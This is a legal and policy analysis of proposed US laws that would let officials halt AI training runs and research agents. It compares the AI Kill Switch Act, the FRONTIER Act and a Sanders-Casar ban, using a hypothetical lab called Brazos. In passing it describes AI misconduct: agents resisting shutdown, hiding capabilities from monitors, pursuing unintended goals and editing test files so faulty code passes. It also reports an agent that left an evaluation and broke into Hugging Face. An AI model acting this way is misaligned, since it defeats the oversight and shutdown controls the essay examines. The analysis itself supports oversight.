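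## Is the weakness of these laws the main case for a standby law?

The weakness of existing laws is the main reason to give officials the power to stop a training run and research agents inside an American company. The bill whose sponsor wants a vote before January would leave much of this gap in the law open. Weak existing laws are a less compelling reason to pass standby laws in general, meaning statutes passed before a crisis that let officials order a halt when stated conditions are met. Two other reasons to legislate, restraining presidents and letting officials see what happens inside AI companies, would hold even if existing laws proved stronger than they look.

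### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would let homeland security officials intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

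The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that sells access to an AI system, if developing the system took computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts operators whose systems are only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

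The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
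- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The secretary must consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. It can require the company to stop running the system, cut off some or all users, or shut the system down. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, and officials then check compliance by audit or inspection. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

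A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. The bill doesn't stop that court from suspending the order under the usual test for a stay.

Under the bill, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. These fines are far larger than those under section 706, but the bill has no prison term, and the department must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine. A company that defied an order for 30 days would owe at most $600 million, which it might think worth paying to finish a model ahead of its rivals. The attorney general could also ask a judge for an injunction, which would probably worry executives more than the fine.

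### What the bill would reach at Brazos

Brazos's research agents are copies of the model it sells, so an order to stop running that model should stop the agents too. Lieu's bill requires outside customers in its definition of a covered company, but not in its definition of covered technology. Once Brazos qualifies through its public service, the bill seems to cover its own use of the same system, although Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes it as covering only systems offered to third parties. No existing emergency law covers the agents as clearly.

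The bill may not cover the training run, because it never mentions training. The government could argue that other actions are possible because the bill says an order "may include" those listed, and that the half-trained successor may already have used $100 million of computing. A judge would probably hesitate to find a power over training in a list about running models and cutting off users. Lieu's own description of the bill, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), refers to cases in which a deployed model goes rogue.

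The trigger is late because an incident must already have happened, whereas officials in the Brazos example want to act before the company loses control. It is also broad, because AI agents often pursue goals that nobody intended, at least in small ways. An agent that edits a test file to make its faulty code appear to pass arguably meets the fourth definition. With several thousand agents at work, officials could probably find such an incident on any day. The requirement of proportion would then limit them, since a doctored test file hardly justifies closing a company's research program.

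Another problem is that the exclusion for structured testing might keep the bill from covering the OpenAI breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the agent left the test when it reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", without that condition. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence about systems that escape from a test.

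The bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it in the session that ends in early January.

### Dollars or operations

A standby law would not apply to a model that falls below its threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

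The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, so whether it would cover those models depends on the price of computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million, the bill's threshold, buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. At that price, the bill would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations but could miss one trained with 5 × 10^25. If the rent fell by half, the bill would miss both.

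The bill may cover more models than this calculation suggests, because it counts the computing used to develop a system, which could include experiments and failed runs as well as the final run. The Department of Homeland Security could also lower the threshold in its yearly update. So the bill would probably cover many of today's leading models, though a developer with an unusually efficient method might fall outside it for a while.

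The other House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a more serious problem. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill would therefore not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Better measures are hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. Congress could instead let officials name a particular model whatever its size, but that would make the law less predictable for developers.

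### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 on the same day as Lieu's bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Most of the bill covers safety plans, audits and incident reports, but section 8 comes closer than any other proposal in Congress to creating a power to halt AI development.

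The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, including by evading its developer's control. The secretary could act without a foreign threat, a foreign interest in the property, or any harm having happened yet.

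Commerce could issue a provisional order the same night, without a hearing if the danger left no time for one. That order would last at most 45 days. Brazos could request a hearing within the first 10 days, and Commerce would have to prove its case and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Commerce would have to lift any order once the danger had passed.

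Brazos could ask a court to suspend the provisional order only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. Its other arguments would have to wait for the final order and a federal trial court in Washington. In the low estimate for a doubtful IEEPA order, Brazos got an injunction after 12 days. Under the standby law, it might wait a month or more before it could make the same arguments.

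A violation would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and helped Brazos evade it, such as a cloud company that rented chips to Brazos for the same run.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations and that somebody has made available or used in commerce. A half-trained successor may meet neither condition, which could be a serious drafting flaw. A judge would probably try to avoid this reading, because it would make the power over development nearly pointless and because the bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. Congress should still fix the definition rather than rely on a judge to do it.

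Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that Trahan had published a revised outline with more room for state laws, but that no new bill text had followed.

### A ban that starts at once

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill much stronger than these laws in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

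The pause would begin when the law took effect, without officials having to find a danger at Brazos or anywhere else, so this would not be a standby law. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new cabinet-level agency would monitor AI systems throughout their lives and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who violated the pause or the ban could get up to 20 years in prison. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves it.

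The sponsors' definitions need work. Their summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing products arguably fit that description. The summary also doesn't define "advanced AI development", so it is hard to tell where the pause would start.

Gioino writes that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but that Democrats won both houses in November and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. Supporters would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

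### The bills and the gaps

| Gap in existing law | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic threat | Covered after an incident | Covered before harm occurs | Covered |
| Domestic property | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Training run | Not mentioned | Covered above 10^26 operations | Paused |
| Research agents | Probably covered | Covered above 10^26 operations | Depends on the definitions |
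| Speed | Same night, once there is an incident | Same night | No order needed |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not directly required | Agency supervises removal of shutdown resistance |
| Highest penalty for a company | $20 million a day | $10 million a day | Dissolution |
| Longest prison term | None | 10 years | 20 years |

The two House bills would work better together than alone. Lieu's bill would make companies keep a working off switch, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials use it before anything went wrong. Neither bill clearly lets officials forbid Brazos from copying its weights to another of its own data centers. An order under the FRONTIER Act would still apply to the copy, so Brazos could not lawfully resume training there, but inspectors would have to know about the copy to enforce the order.

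### The case from inadequacy

Lieu's office complained that Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The broader argument for a standby law is that without a clear statute, a halt will be slow, open to challenge or aimed at the wrong activity.

The weakest complaint about these laws is that they are slow. An IEEPA order or an export-control letter can take effect the night it is issued. The delay comes earlier, when officials have to find foreign-owned chips or evidence of an attempted theft before they can issue a defensible order.

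The complaint about legal challenges is much stronger. Lack of statutory authority is Brazos's best argument under both IEEPA and section 706, and a statute that named training and internal use would largely remove it. The president would move from the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories of presidential power to the strongest. Judges who apply the major questions doctrine would also have the clear congressional authorization they look for.

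Officials relying on existing law also have a reason to focus on whatever it covers. In June, Commerce had authority over foreign users, so the order addressed them, even though the reported danger was a gap in the model's safeguards. At Brazos, officials worried about an engineering failure would be tempted to present it as a problem with spies or leased chips. That would mislead the judge, and it would also mislead Brazos's engineers about what to fix. A law that let officials state their real reason would lead to a better order, even if Brazos never challenged it.

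This argument supports only laws that fill the gap. It supports section 8 of the FRONTIER Act well, once Congress fixes the definitions and the threshold. It supports the AI Kill Switch Act less, because that bill does not cover training and applies only after an incident.

### Whether existing levers already work

An opponent of new legislation could answer that the government got what it wanted from Anthropic in June. OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request until they cleared a wider launch in July. Such informal pressure is faster than any statute and leaves room for negotiation.

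Informal pressure worked on public releases, though, where companies are unusually easy to influence because everyone can see whether a product is available and the developer needs the government's goodwill to get it back on the market. If a company keeps its best model for internal research, officials have no launch to delay. Informal pressure is also weakest against the company that most needs stopping, one that believes it is weeks from a decisive lead and doubts that the government can lawfully intervene.

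June's events give good reason to doubt that Congress needs to create a new power over public access, but they are weak evidence that the government could stop a training run.

### Restraining a power already in use

Some critics worry instead that the executive branch already has too much control over AI. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June letter made it hard for developers to treat a supposedly voluntary program as optional. An executive order of June 2 had asked developers to cooperate with the government on new models, and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. In early August the administration reportedly finished the program's rules but kept them secret.

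The center gives hypothetical examples of how a president could abuse such a system. Officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a powerful model and exclude the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. In August a federal judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them, which gives some support to the worry about favoritism.

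The center says Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. It wants those limits to apply whichever law the president uses.

Dario Amodei had asked for a similar bargain in June, days before Commerce's letter arrived. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able "to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei runs one of the companies that such a law would regulate, and he might benefit if it slowed his rivals. His proposal covers deployment, so by itself it would not stop Brazos's training run.

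The House bills differ sharply on whether officials could still use existing laws. The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Brazos could sue to block an order that relied on IEEPA or an export-control letter for that purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add a new power without changing existing ones, as Senator Lieberman's 2010 bill would have done.

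The exclusivity clause applies only to frontier models. If a dangerous model were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials could use only the old laws against it, and the new safeguards would not protect its developer. A president might also avoid the clause by claiming that an order was about theft by a foreign state rather than catastrophic risk.

The need to restrain presidents is a better reason than the weakness of existing laws for the expiry dates, written findings and court review in section 8. But it doesn't explain why the section covers training, because no president has yet tried to stop a training run. The weakness of existing laws supports that part of the bill.

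### Seeing inside the company

Officials can't halt work they don't know about. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs. The company proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. That change would be very hard to detect from outside, and another company might not have disclosed it.

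A duty to report might therefore help more than a power to order a halt. At Brazos, officials would learn about the research agents while there was still time to ask questions. The duty would also strengthen any later order in court, under any statute, because judges respond better to logs and test results than to general fears.

Both House bills include such duties, with very different deadlines. Lieu's bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is long enough to finish training a half-trained model. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire outside verifiers with continuous access, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

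Shutting down AI systems takes technical ability as well as legal authority. No law now requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of shutting them down, according to Lieu's office. Cutting the power to one building is simple, but a company whose agents run on several clouds may not have a tested way of stopping them all. Even officials with full legal authority would depend on engineers who had never practiced the procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act adds most to existing law in this area, and its sponsors could defend that part without mentioning IEEPA.

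Still, information and off switches don't stop a company that wants to continue. If Brazos reported the danger honestly and then kept training, officials would have to rely on the same doubtful statutes. Reporting and shutdown duties should probably come first, because a halt depends on them, but the government would also need the authority to order one.

### The argument for fewer emergency powers

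The legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver think that emergency powers should shrink. From that position, a standby law for AI looks like another power for presidents who already have too many. The history of the National Emergencies Act gives this view plenty of support. Officials could easily abuse a power that lets them act overnight, on secret evidence, against a company that shapes what millions of people read.

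Two replies seem persuasive. A law with its own definition of danger and an automatic end date is much narrower than a general emergency power, and the FRONTIER Act would not depend on a presidential declaration. Congress could also explicitly replace broader powers with a limited power over AI, as the exclusivity clause does for one kind of danger.

The objection is stronger against the AI Kill Switch Act, whose fourth kind of incident covers almost any unintended behavior and whose orders have no end date. Limiting orders to 45 days and requiring a more serious incident to trigger them would answer much of the objection. Someone who thinks presidents will always stretch such definitions would still object, and presidents' past use of IEEPA gives some support to that view.

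### If courts read IEEPA broadly

Suppose the Supreme Court unexpectedly held that foreign chips and rivals make an AI danger foreign enough for IEEPA, and that foreign shareholders have an interest in everything a company owns. The president could then use IEEPA to halt Brazos, and violating the order could lead to 20 years in prison. The argument that existing laws are too weak would lose most of its force, but not all of it, because IEEPA still wouldn't require companies to keep an off switch before an emergency.

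On that reading, a president could close nearly any large American company and keep it closed by renewing the emergency every year, so the case for restraint would become much stronger. A standby law would still be worth passing, but mainly for its limits. The exclusivity clause would become the most valuable part of the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act, which does not change IEEPA, would lose much of its purpose except for its shutdown and reporting duties.

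A broad reading of these laws would do less to meet the need for information. It would let officials demand more records from domestic companies, but only after the president had declared an emergency. Officials need the information earlier, to decide whether there is an emergency.

### If companies challenged the new law

Under a new statute, IEEPA's exception for information would no longer matter, but the government could still be sued under the First Amendment. An order to stop training would probably survive such a suit, for the same reasons as under existing law. A good record from Congress would also help the government, as it did in *TikTok v. Garland*.

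The reason for the order could also affect how strictly a court reviews it. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a system's actions, such as resisting a shutdown, so it has little to do with anyone's message. The FRONTIER Act also covers a model that gives people help with weapons when that help isn't publicly available. An order on that ground would depend on the content of the model's answers, and a judge might apply strict scrutiny. Officials worried about loss of control should rely only on the part of the FRONTIER Act's definition that covers it.

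Brazos's best constitutional argument might be about the limit on court review. The FRONTIER Act lets a company claim immediately that the law is unconstitutional, but it doesn't clearly let the company claim that a particular order is unconstitutional, for instance because officials issued it to punish criticism. A company with Anthropic's history might have to stay closed for weeks before a judge could hear its strongest argument. Courts expect very clear language before they accept that Congress has barred them from hearing a constitutional claim, so a judge might read the limit narrowly or refuse to apply it. Congress could avoid this dispute by allowing retaliation claims from the first day.

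Neither bill's emergency section offers compensation, and courts might not treat a 45-day halt as a taking. Congress might still choose to compensate developers for halts that turn out to be mistaken. A developer that expected payment would have less reason to hide a dangerous result.

These challenges do little to weaken the argument that existing laws are inadequate, because Brazos could also raise nearly all of them against an IEEPA order. The standby statute would take away Brazos's best defense and leave it with the weaker ones. That would change only if the Supreme Court held that training a model is protected speech, which would make a halt harder to defend under any law. The duty to keep a working off switch would be the easiest part of the statute to defend in court, since it doesn't stop anyone from training or publishing anything until someone uses the switch.
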